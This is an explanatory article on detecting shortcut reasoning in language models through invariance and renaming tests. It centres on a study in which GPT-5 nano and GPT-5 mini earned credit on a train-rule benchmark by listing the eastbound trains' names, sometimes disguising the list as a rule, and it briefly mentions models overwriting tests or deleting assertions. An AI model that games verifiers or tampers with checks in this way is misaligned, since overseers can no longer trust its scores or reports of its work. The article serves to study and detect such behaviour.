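# Detecting shortcut reasoning from a model's outputs alone

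## What is shortcut reasoning, and what can a tester without access to internals see?

A language model takes a shortcut when it gets credit for an answer without doing the reasoning that the task's designers meant it to require. Benchmark scores measure only the credit earned, so a high score does not show how much of that reasoning the model did. A model that owes its score to shortcuts may do badly on tasks where those shortcuts don't work.

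*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model receives facts about some trains, such as the colours of their cars, and a label for each train, eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". On one of these problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini instead listed the eastbound trains by name, from train 0 to train 9. The list doesn't explain the labels and can't be used to classify a new train. The program that marked the answers accepted it because it checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right labels for the trains in the problem.

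### What counts as a shortcut

Whether something is a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted. Someone who needed only a record of which trains went east would be content with a list of their names. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a review of the problem across machine learning, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". A tester therefore has to state the intended reasoning before calling something a shortcut. The train task makes this fairly easy because it asks for a minimal rule that captures a pattern in the trains' attributes, and a list of names mentions no attributes.

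Unlike a shortcut, an ordinary error earns no credit. If the model answers "trains with blue cars go east" when it is the trains with red cars that do, the checker rejects the rule and the score falls. A shortcut raises the score, so a tester can't detect it from the score.

A legitimate alternative method earns credit in a way the designers may not have expected, but it still does the task. A pupil who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 by multiplying 50 by 101 skips ninety-nine additions, which would please most teachers, though perhaps not one who set the sum purely as addition practice. The train task also has many correct answers, because reordering a rule's conditions or renaming its variables doesn't change its meaning. A checker therefore cannot simply compare the model's rule with a reference answer, and Helff and colleagues note that evaluators often check the labels instead.

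Memorised recall is harder to classify. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Bob, who learns a history chapter by rote and looks like a better student than Alice, who tried to understand it, because the exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had. Recall is a shortcut if the task should require reasoning, but not if it tests knowledge. It is still worth distinguishing from the list of trains, because different tests expose the two. A model can recall only what was in its training data, so recall fails on a newly written problem, while listing the trains works just as well there.

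### Earlier cases

Psychologists encountered shortcut reasoning long before machine learning existed. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended movements by the people asking. It failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. Geirhos and colleagues report a similar story, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze despite their poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. In both cases, changing something that should not have mattered made the animals fail.

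*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests systematically for shortcuts in programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program could get this right by checking only that every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. But it would then also accept the invalid inference from "The actor was paid by the judge" to "The actor paid the judge". In the standard training data, 2,158 examples supported this word-overlap rule and only 261 contradicted it, so a program that used the rule would seldom be penalized in training.

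McCoy and colleagues built a test of 30,000 sentence pairs to check whether models rely on word overlap or two narrower versions of that rule of thumb. The rule of thumb gives the right answer for only half the pairs. They tested four models that had scored well on the ordinary test, including BERT, then among the best available. On the new test, the models were nearly always right when the rule of thumb was right. When it was wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%.

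Geirhos and colleagues then gave a general account of shortcuts, which they define as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. The list of trains fits this definition. Their toy example is a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In its training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could sort the pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules work on new pictures made the same way, so testing on such pictures can't show which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had relied on position.

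BERT and the image networks in these experiments were earlier classifiers that chose from a few fixed labels, and they learned shortcuts from accidental patterns in their training data. Their scores are weak evidence about the reasoning models of 2026, which write out long working before they answer. Those models also go through a further kind of training, which can produce shortcuts in another way.

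### How a reward for correct outputs can teach shortcuts

This further training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes an answer to a problem, and a program called a verifier marks it correct or incorrect. The verifier may compare a number with the known solution, run code against a set of tests, or check the labels a rule assigns. The result becomes the reward, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely.

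The reward depends only on what the verifier checks, so a weak verifier can reinforce shortcuts, but it doesn't always. Suppose that on a hard train problem a model finds a real rule in one attempt out of ten, while a list of the trains passes every time. Trying to find a real rule then gets an average reward of 0.1 and a list gets 1, so training pushes the model towards lists. On an easy problem, where the model always finds the rule, both get 1 and training favors neither. The model also has to produce a list at least once before the reward can reinforce it.

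Code has the same problem. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a verifier may run only the visible tests, or accept printed text as evidence of success, and so reward a program that does not do what it should. The paper looks for such flaws before training by fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many varied outputs. Other researchers have caught models tampering with the checker itself, for example by overwriting tests or deleting assertions. The list of trains is subtler because it meets the checker's criteria without altering the checker.

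Better verifiers help, but they do not remove the difficulty. If the answer to a question is a single number, even a flawless verifier rewards the right number however the model arrived at it. Anyone who reads the list of trains can see the shortcut, but a reader who sees only "42" cannot tell whether the model took one.

### What a tester can see

How much a tester can see beyond a model's answer depends on the access the developer grants. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, where the tester chooses inputs and studies outputs, from white-box access, where the tester has full access to the system. White-box access includes the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Grey-box access gives a limited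 view of these internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the same labels but sets different boundaries between them, so it is safer to state what a tester can access than to rely on the label.

| What the tester gets | What it contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | The model's answers to inputs the tester chooses | Black-box |
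| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write each word or piece of a word | Grey-box |
| Reasoning traces | The text the model writes while working towards its answer | Sometimes part of black-box access, in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* |
| Fine-tuning | The chance to train the model further on the tester's own data | White-box for Casper and colleagues; grey-box in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* |
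| Weights and activations | The computation itself, and usually the means to alter it | White-box; grey-box if the view is partial |

A tester with strictly black-box access sees no weights, activations or hidden reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations.

The main commercial interfaces offer only a little more than this as of December 2026. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most such work, states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary and see how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the reasoning used. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's equivalent guide for the Claude models, developers can get only summaries, which a different model writes. By default, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return no reasoning text, and a request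 to print the reasoning in the answer may be refused. Google also returns only summaries for its Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

It is less clear whether a tester can get token probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted an error message according to which reasoning models do not support them, but also reported getting some from GPT-5.1. These are user reports about older models, and OpenAI may treat its current ones differently.

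According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and its remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI also plans to remove the August 2025 versions of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from its API on 11 December 2026, according to the same page. After that, outsiders will not normally be able to repeat experiments on those models, which is an underrated weakness of black-box research on commercial models.

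To see weights and activations, an outside tester generally needs an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass the model's raw reasoning trace to users, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

Outsiders also usually lack a model's training history, which Casper and colleagues class as "outside-the-box" information. For instance, Helff and colleagues could only presume which of OpenAI's models had been trained with RLVR.

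### Three claims about shortcuts

People who report shortcuts may be claiming any of three things, and outputs support these claims to very different degrees. The most modest claim is that a particular output is a shortcut. A tester can establish this for the list of trains from the task and the text alone, and it would be just as true if a person had typed the list.

A larger claim is that a model tends to produce shortcuts. This claim is about a rate, which depends on the problems and settings the tester chose. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, for example, BERT was right 39% of the time on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. It was right 0% of the time when the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first. A single figure for word overlap would have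 hidden that difference.

The most ambitious claim is that a certain internal process produced the shortcuts, such as that the model has a strategy of listing the examples and acts on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Supporting a claim about internal process requires bridging that gap. McCoy and colleagues were mostly careful not to claim this much, concluding that their models' behaviour was "consistent with" the rules of thumb, which leaves room for other explanations. They could go further with one of the four models only because they knew its design. That model receives no information about word order, so it cannot distinguish word overlap from its two narrower versions.

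Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models use the listing trick "primarily as a deliberate fallback" when a problem is too hard for them. But they acknowledge in their limitations that their method cannot distinguish a strategy that the model explicitly represents from one that emerges implicitly. They are right about this, so their results do not support the word "deliberate".

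## How does an invariance test work?

In an invariance test, the tester changes a detail of a problem that shouldn't affect the answer, then checks whether the answer stays the same. Pfungst did this with Clever Hans by hiding the questioner. With a language model, a tester can change the names, the wording or the order of the facts, which requires only black-box access.

### The procedure

Suppose the problem is: "Mara has 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many does she have left?" The tester first states what should decide the answer, which here is the three numbers and what Mara does with them (3 × 8 − 5 = 19). The tester then chooses an edit that changes none of this, such as renaming the girl Ines and replacing the pencils with marbles. Before running the model, the tester must show that the correct answer is still 19. It is, because the calculation uses neither the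 name nor the object. The tester then runs the model on both versions and compares its answers.

Write x for the original problem, T for the edit and f(x) for the model's answer to x. The model is invariant under T if, for every problem the test covers,

f(T(x)) = f(x)

The equals sign means the same answer, not the same text, so "19" and "nineteen" count as equal. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò et al., 2026) uses almost the same definition but also requires the reasoning steps to match. That is stricter, because a model can reach 19 in two different ways that both use valid reasoning.

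Other edits should change the answer in a known way:

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

Here T′ is the change to the answer that corresponds to the edit. If the tester doubles both the number of pencils in each box and the number Mara gives away, the answer should also double, to 3 × 16 − 10 = 38. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. Invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the answer unchanged.

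Neither equation includes the correct answer, so a tester can run these tests without solving the problem. If the problem has only one correct answer and the edit preserves it, different answers before and after the edit mean that at least one is wrong. Matching answers are less informative because both may be wrong.

### Making sure the edit is harmless

For formal problems, a tester can often prove that an edit preserves the answer. Since (−x)² = x², a program that squares numbers must give the same result for 7 and −7. It is harder to be sure of this with ordinary language. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) points out that changing "tallest" to "highest" in a question about buildings keeps the answer the same, while changing "great" to "superb" in a film review may make the review more positive.

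Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two other models, using 36 kinds of edit. The models broke the expected relation in 18% of the tests, but when the researchers checked 967 of these violations by hand, only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty edit. For example, an edit meant to add a small spelling mistake turned "the capital of Chile" into "the apitpul of Chile". Other false alarms came from the comparison, for instance when the software did not recognise that two differently worded outputs both said the answer was unknown. All three models are now old, but faulty edits can also cause false alarms in tests of newer models.

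People can catch many of these mistakes. For *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote small edits to test items, and four people per item checked whether each edit worked as intended and whether the correct label had changed. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of closely related questions that most people find easy. After an audit, they removed 115 of the 251 groups because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had drifted from the original task. Without the audit, they could have mistaken many faults in the questions for model errors.

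### From software testing to language models

The method comes from software engineering. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) wanted to test programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route through a large network. They ran the program again with the start and destination swapped. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance should stay the same, although the program may return a different route. If the distance changes, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the true distance. They called this metamorphic testing because the new tests evolve from old ones.

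One of their examples, a program that solves systems of linear equations, illustrates both formulas. Swapping two equations should leave the solution unchanged, while swapping two columns of coefficients should swap the two corresponding values in the solution.

Chen and colleagues were especially interested in tests that a program had already passed. They describe a faulty search program that correctly reports that 25 is in sixth place in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The same program cannot find 18 or 40, because it skips an entry each time it moves to the upper half of the list. Only the searches for these neighbouring numbers exposed the fault. A tester looking for shortcuts in a language model faces much the same problem, because a correct answer can come from a faulty procedure.

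Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea for language software in a method called CheckList, which includes invariance tests and "directional expectation" tests, in which an edit should move the output in a known direction. They tried it on commercial systems that rate how positive a text is, using tweets about airlines. Swapping one place name for another should not affect the rating, but it changed the prediction of Google's system in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame." should not make a tweet more positive, but the rating rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. Neither test required labeled tweets. The directional test is looser than the second formula because it predicts only which way the rating should not move. CheckList's third type of test uses simple examples with known answers.

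*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes almost the reverse of an invariance test. A contrast set is a group of small edits to one test item that usually change the correct answer. In one item, an officer's career followed a normal course "once" she was picked as an astronaut. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events but leaves nearly every other word unchanged, so a model that relies on those other words will probably give its old answer.

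The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models did worse on the edited items in all ten. In one dataset, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, the model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and it got every item right in only 30.1% of the sets. People who took both versions of four datasets scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, while the models scored 4.6 to 15.2 points lower on the same four, so the edited items being harder probably doesn't explain the models' whole drop.

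### Why the tester also needs edits that change the answer

A program that always prints "19" passes every invariance test but fails when the tester changes the number of pencils.

Real shortcuts ignore only part of the input, but they can still pass invariance tests. The word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues studied ignores word order, so it would pass any invariance test that only reorders words. To expose it, they needed sentence pairs in which word order determines the right answer.

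Edits that change the correct answer are not enough by themselves either. Suppose a model reverses its answer to a yes-or-no question whenever the wording changes. If it gets the original question right, it will also get every edited version right, as long as each edit reverses the correct answer. Rewording the question without changing its meaning would reveal the flaw, because the model would still reverse its answer.

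Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found image classifiers that were both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. Fixing one fault can make the other worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested networks that had been made robust to small, irrelevant changes. When they altered images slightly, but enough that people put them in a different class, these networks still gave their original answers. The trade-off may be weaker in language models, but a developer who trains a model to pass invariance tests should still check that it has not learned to ignore relevant changes.

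### Asking the model again, or checking the same output again

The tests described so far change the input and run the model again to measure how it tends to respond across a range of inputs. Another design tests a single output by running the model once and checking that output against both the original task and an altered one.

Helff and colleagues use the second design on the train problems, under the name isomorphic perturbation testing. If y is the model's output and V(y, x) is the verifier's verdict on y for task x, they count y as a shortcut when

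V(y, x) = correct, but V(y, T(x)) = incorrect

The test renames the trains and cars and changes nothing else. The rule "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car" still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't, because no train has those names any more.

The two designs are easy to confuse, and the choice between them can reverse the result. Suppose the tester renames the trains and asks the model again. The model can list the trains under their new names, and a verifier that checks only the labels will accept this list too. The output has changed exactly as the names did, so f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)) holds and the model passes, even though both of its outputs are shortcuts.

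A tester can recheck the same output only if it can be applied to another task, as a rule or a computer program can. The pencil problem's answer, "19", can't be reused this way, so the tester has to ask the model again. However, a model may answer differently on a second run even if nothing has changed. Rechecking a fixed output avoids this problem, but the verdict applies only to that output, and the model might produce a real rule on the next run.

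### Measuring the results

A tester who asks a model many problems in several variants can summarise the answers in four common ways. The invented results below cover five problems, each asked in its original wording and in three edited versions that have the same correct answer.

| Problem | Correct answer | Original | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
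| 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

Mean accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. The model got 4, 3, 2, 4 and 0 answers right on the five problems, for a total of 13 out of 20, or 65%.

Agreement is the share of pairs of variants that received the same answer, whether right or wrong. Four variants make six pairs, so there are 30 pairs in all. The matching pairs number 6, 3, 1, 6 and 6, for a total of 22 out of 30, or 73%. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) call this kind of stability "consistency" when the wording changes but the meaning does not.

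Problem 5 gets a perfect score for agreement even though all four answers are wrong. In real tests, too, a more stable model can score lower. Of the seven models that de Zarzà and colleagues tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable, with edits moving its score by less than 0.05 in 79.6% of cases. Hermes-4-70B was that stable in only 50.7% of cases, but its average score was 0.667, compared with 0.514 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. This comparison is rough because it uses only 19 problems and the score measures how closely the text resembles a reference solution.

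A stricter measure is the share of problems that the model gets right in every variant. Only problems 1 and 4 qualify, so the figure is 2 out of 5, or 40%. *UGMathBench* (2025), a test of undergraduate mathematics, calls this "effective accuracy" and treats it as a measure of true reasoning, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a count of right answers. The figure also depends on the number of variants. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each variant right would get all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

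Kelly and colleagues use an even stricter version, which requires four correct runs on each of four related questions. They run each question six times and calculate the chance that four of those runs, drawn at random, are all correct. If one of the six runs is wrong, that chance is one third. They multiply the chances for the four questions in each group and average the results over all groups. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on this measure and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0%, although their mean accuracies were much closer, at 97.8% and 91.2%. Not all of this difference reflects wrong answers, since refusals alone lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 points. Some variants also have a different correct answer from the original, so the score doesn't measure invariance alone.

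The last measure is the gap in accuracy between the original and altered versions. In the table, the model got 4 of 5 originals right (80%) and 9 of 15 altered versions (60%), a gap of 20 percentage points. This is also a relative fall of 25%, so it matters which figure a paper reports. Papers also define "reasoning gap" differently. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) uses it for the drop from fixed problems to altered versions, and found gaps of 58% to 80% for leading models of the time. *UGMathBench* uses it for the drop from mean accuracy to effective accuracy, which in the table is from 65% to 40%.

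A fair gap compares a model's scores on the original and edited versions of the same problems. Otmakhova and colleagues, for example, include only originals that have an edited counterpart. Even then, a gap of zero does not show that the model is invariant. If editing makes the model fail one problem it had solved and solve another it had failed, the two changes cancel out in the gap, but both lower agreement.

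## What did renaming the objects reveal about frontier reasoning models?

In April 2026, Helff and colleagues used renaming to look for shortcuts in 14 language models, including GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it. The smaller versions often listed trains instead of finding a rule, which the GPT-4 models never did. The researchers attribute the difference to RLVR. Their comparison of models is weak evidence for this, but they also ran a training experiment that gives much better support for a narrower claim.

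### The two-train example

The models write their answers in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The study's smallest example has two trains with one car each:

| Train | Its car | Colour of the car | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0 | red | eastbound |
| train1 | car1 | blue | westbound |

The last column gives the labels and the others give the facts. In Prolog, the facts are statements such as "has_car(train0, car0)". A genuine rule for these labels is:

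```
eastbound(Train) :- has_car(Train, Car), car_color(Car, red).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the comma before "car_color" means "and". Words that begin with a capital letter are variables, so the rule applies to any train that has a red car. The shortcut simply repeats the labels:

```
eastbound(train0).    westbound(train1).
```

Extensional verification runs an answer on the original trains and accepts it if it labels every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound. The genuine rule passes because train0 has a red car and train1 has only a blue one. The list also passes, because its first line makes train0 eastbound, nothing in it makes train1 eastbound, and Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false.

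Isomorphic verification runs the same answer on a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name:

| Train | Its car | Colour of the car | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | c1 | red | eastbound |
| t2 | c2 | blue | westbound |

The colour names stay the same because a genuine rule may use them. The rule about red cars still works, since t1 has the red car c1 and t2 has only the blue car c2. The list fails because Prolog can't derive from it that t1 is eastbound.

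Using new names matters because a list could pass by luck if the tester only shuffled the old names among the trains. With two trains, this would happen half the time.

The general criterion uses the same two checks. Let B be the facts, E⁺ the statements that the eastbound trains are eastbound, and E⁻ the same statement about each westbound train. An answer H solves the task if

B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

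where ⊨ means "entails". Let Φ be the renaming, which gives each object its own new name. Then H is a shortcut if it solves (B, E⁺, E⁻) but does not solve (Φ(B), Φ(E⁺), Φ(E⁻)).

A rule that doesn't depend on names cannot fail in this way. If Prolog derives that train0 is eastbound, replacing each old name in the derivation with the new one gives a valid derivation that t1 is eastbound. The rule stays the same because it contains no names to replace. The argument also works in reverse, so renaming cannot make Prolog classify a westbound train as eastbound.

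An answer that fails only after the renaming must therefore depend on the names, but it need not be just a list of them. "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car or is train7" would count as a shortcut if train7 is eastbound and has no red car, even though the part about red cars is a real rule. But a shortcut that uses no names passes the test.

The comparison also works outside the train task. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) trains a model with a verifier that has a known loophole, then regrades the same final answer with the loophole removed.

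### The benchmark

The tasks are train problems from SLR-Bench, which Helff, Omar and colleagues built with an automatic generator (*SLR*, 2025). The generator writes a hidden rule, then creates random trains and labels each one by applying the rule, until it has equal numbers of eastbound and westbound trains. Every task therefore has at least one genuine solution and is very unlikely to appear in a model's training data.

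The benchmark has 20 levels. A level 1 task has two trains and a hidden rule with one condition, while a level 20 task has 32 trains and a rule with five conditions. Higher levels also describe more features of the cars, such as their roofs, wheels and loads. In *ReaComp* (2026), language models mostly failed at levels 16 to 20, but a program that searches systematically for rules solved 30% to 50% of those tasks.

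For the shortcut study, Helff and colleagues used 1,000 tasks in four tiers of 250, called basic, easy, medium and hard. Each model gave one answer per task, and the researchers ran both checks on it. Their accuracy figures count only answers that still work after the renaming.

### What the models did

| Model | Accuracy | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
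| GPT-5 | 82% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 80% | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 68% | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 55% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47% | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 39% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 12% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 (three sizes) | 34–47% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
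| Four GPT-4 models and GPT-5 chat | 28–60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. For GPT-5 mini at high effort, the study reports 84 shortcuts in its text and 83 in its table, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 reasoning models, produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts. On the hard tier it took a shortcut in 184 of 250 tasks and found a genuine rule in only about 3%. A benchmark that used only extensional verification would have scored it at roughly 77% on that tier.

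The full GPT-5, by contrast, took a shortcut in only four of the about 180 tasks where it failed to find a genuine rule, though it could have listed the trains in all of them. With one answer per task, the difference between four shortcuts and another model's zero could easily be chance. The study's claim that RLVR-trained models "consistently" produce shortcuts fits GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini much better than it fits GPT-5.

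The shortcuts took two forms. In the blatant form, the model gives no rule and just lists the eastbound trains by name, as GPT-5 mini did with train0 to train9. In the disguised form, the list looks like a rule. On one problem, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars, from car0_1 to car10_1. Each car belongs to only one train, so naming the car also identifies the train. Helff and colleagues do not give separate counts for the two forms.

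### Did the prompt rule out a list?

Answering with a list is worse if the instructions clearly forbade it. The benchmark prompt that Helff and colleagues printed in 2025 describes a train's direction as something "to be determined from its composition". It asks for a Prolog rule in the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body." that uses only the predicates defined in the prompt, such as has_car. It also asks for the correct rule with the fewest conditions. It does not explicitly ban naming trains or cars.

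The blatant list breaks these instructions because its lines have no conditions and each applies to one named train, where the prompt requires a variable. The only instruction it arguably follows is the request for few conditions.

The disguised list follows the wording of the prompt more closely. It has the required form and uses a permitted predicate, and a train's cars are, read literally, its composition. Its clearest breach is its length. A model that had settled on a list and then put it into the required format would write the same thing without trying to conceal anything. Helff and colleagues find the disguised form especially concerning and suggest instead that training may have rewarded models for concealing shortcuts.

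In their 2026 paper, the researchers illustrate the task with a stronger instruction to find the "key underlying relational pattern in the train attributes". Both forms are plainly wrong under that instruction. Adding "do not name individual trains or cars" to the prompt and counting the shortcuts again would be a simple way to settle the matter, but the study does not include this test. If the lists disappeared, a loose reading of the instructions would explain many of them.

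Loose wording cannot explain everything, however. GPT-5 mini produced no lists at low effort and 83 at high effort on the same tasks.

### Do harder tasks and more reasoning cause shortcuts?

Helff and colleagues conclude that models turn to shortcuts as tasks get harder. The raw counts fit this, since GPT-5 nano took no shortcuts on the basic tier and 184 on the hard tier. But a model can take a shortcut only on a task where it doesn't give a genuine rule, and there are many more of these tasks on the harder tiers. A fairer measure is the number of shortcuts divided by the number of tasks without a genuine rule. The study's accuracy figures are rounded, so the results below are approximate.

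| Model | Medium tier | Hard tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 of 58 (5%) | 1 of 125 (1%) |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 23 of 65 (35%) | 59 of 140 (42%) |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 14 of 125 (11%) | 18 of 193 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 of 185 (0%) | 0 of 230 (0%) |
| GPT-5 nano | 147 of 220 (67%) | 184 of 243 (76%) |

Measured this way, difficulty has a much smaller effect. For GPT-5 nano, the share rises from 57% on the easy tier to 76% on the hard tier, while the raw count grows fivefold. For GPT-5 mini at medium effort, the share is about the same on both tiers. Most of the increase in shortcuts therefore comes from the shrinking number of honest solutions, and little from a growing preference for lists. Harder tasks in SLR-Bench have more trains, longer rules and more attributes all at once, so the study cannot show which of these matters.

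The confounding works in the opposite direction for effort. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts at higher effort, even though it also found more genuine rules and so had fewer chances to take shortcuts. Across all four tiers, it took shortcuts on 0% of the tasks where it found no genuine rule at low effort, 10% at medium and 40% at high.

This pattern does not hold for every model. A July 2026 copy of the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which the same research group publishes under the name AIML-TUDA, lists 70 shortcuts for GPT-5 nano at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. GPT-OSS 120B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, took 4, 57 and 11 shortcuts at the same levels, while its accuracy rose from 44% to 55% to 68%. A little more reasoning may let a model discover the list, and still more may let it find the real rule instead. The results fit this explanation but don't test it.

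Helff and colleagues also found that shortcuts were concentrated among the longest outputs. This is weaker evidence, because models write more on harder problems, so a long output may just mean the model couldn't solve the problem. When Helff and colleagues sorted one model's answers by length in their 2025 paper, accuracy fell from 96% in the shortest tenth to 0% in the longest.

### Does RLVR explain the difference between models?

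The study's abstract describes shortcuts as specific to reasoning models trained with RLVR and absent in other models. Its table includes two exceptions to a simple version of this claim, the 7B and 32B OLMo-3 reasoning models (7 billion and 32 billion weights), which took no shortcuts. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers trained these models first on worked examples, then on preferences between pairs of answers, and finally with RLVR. RLVR is evidently not enough to produce lists on these tasks.

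Helff and colleagues reply, in effect, that OLMo-3 had not had enough RLVR. OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer under the same set-up, took 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 took none. That difference is unlikely to be chance. But this is one pair of models, and OLMo-3.1 was also less accurate on the basic tier (81% against 99%), so the extra training changed more than its use of lists.

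The researchers could only presume which of OpenAI's closed models were trained with RLVR. The presumption is reasonable, but GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o also differ in age and in how much they write before answering. GPT-4o used about 0.3 million tokens on the whole benchmark, while GPT-5 mini used 1.2 million at low effort and 13.1 million at high effort. GPT-5 mini also took no shortcuts at low effort, although its training was the same as at high effort. The GPT-4 models might therefore have taken no shortcuts because they reasoned so little.

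The Ministral models were meant to separate these two explanations, because the study classes them as reasoning models without RLVR. That label is probably wrong, whichever variant the researchers tested. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes three variants of each model. The developers trained the reasoning variants with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems, following the recipe in *Magistral* (2025). In that recipe, a program compares each mathematical answer with the known solution and runs each piece of code against a set of tests, and the *Magistral* developers call this method RLVR. The instruction-following variants had no such stage, but they are not reasoning models.

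The Ministral results have another weakness. Only 50% of the 14B model's 1,000 answers were valid Prolog, and 47% were genuine rules, so only about 30 answers could have been shortcuts. The 3B model had about 270 such answers, so finding no shortcuts among them is stronger evidence.

Models without RLVR do sometimes name objects in their rules. In 2025, Helff and colleagues found that small models such as Llama-3.2-1B copied particular cars from the prompt into their answers. They described this as a failure of abstraction, in which the model continues the text without working out a rule. About 1% of all answers in that analysis applied the rule to a named object, and none succeeded. But the benchmark's usual check may have made success impossible. According to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, an online version of the test, the benchmark's standard verification program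 is the isomorphic one, and the extensional one is a separate field. GPT-5 nano's score of only 2% on the hard tier suggests that the standard check already rejected lists in 2025.

### Results for newer models

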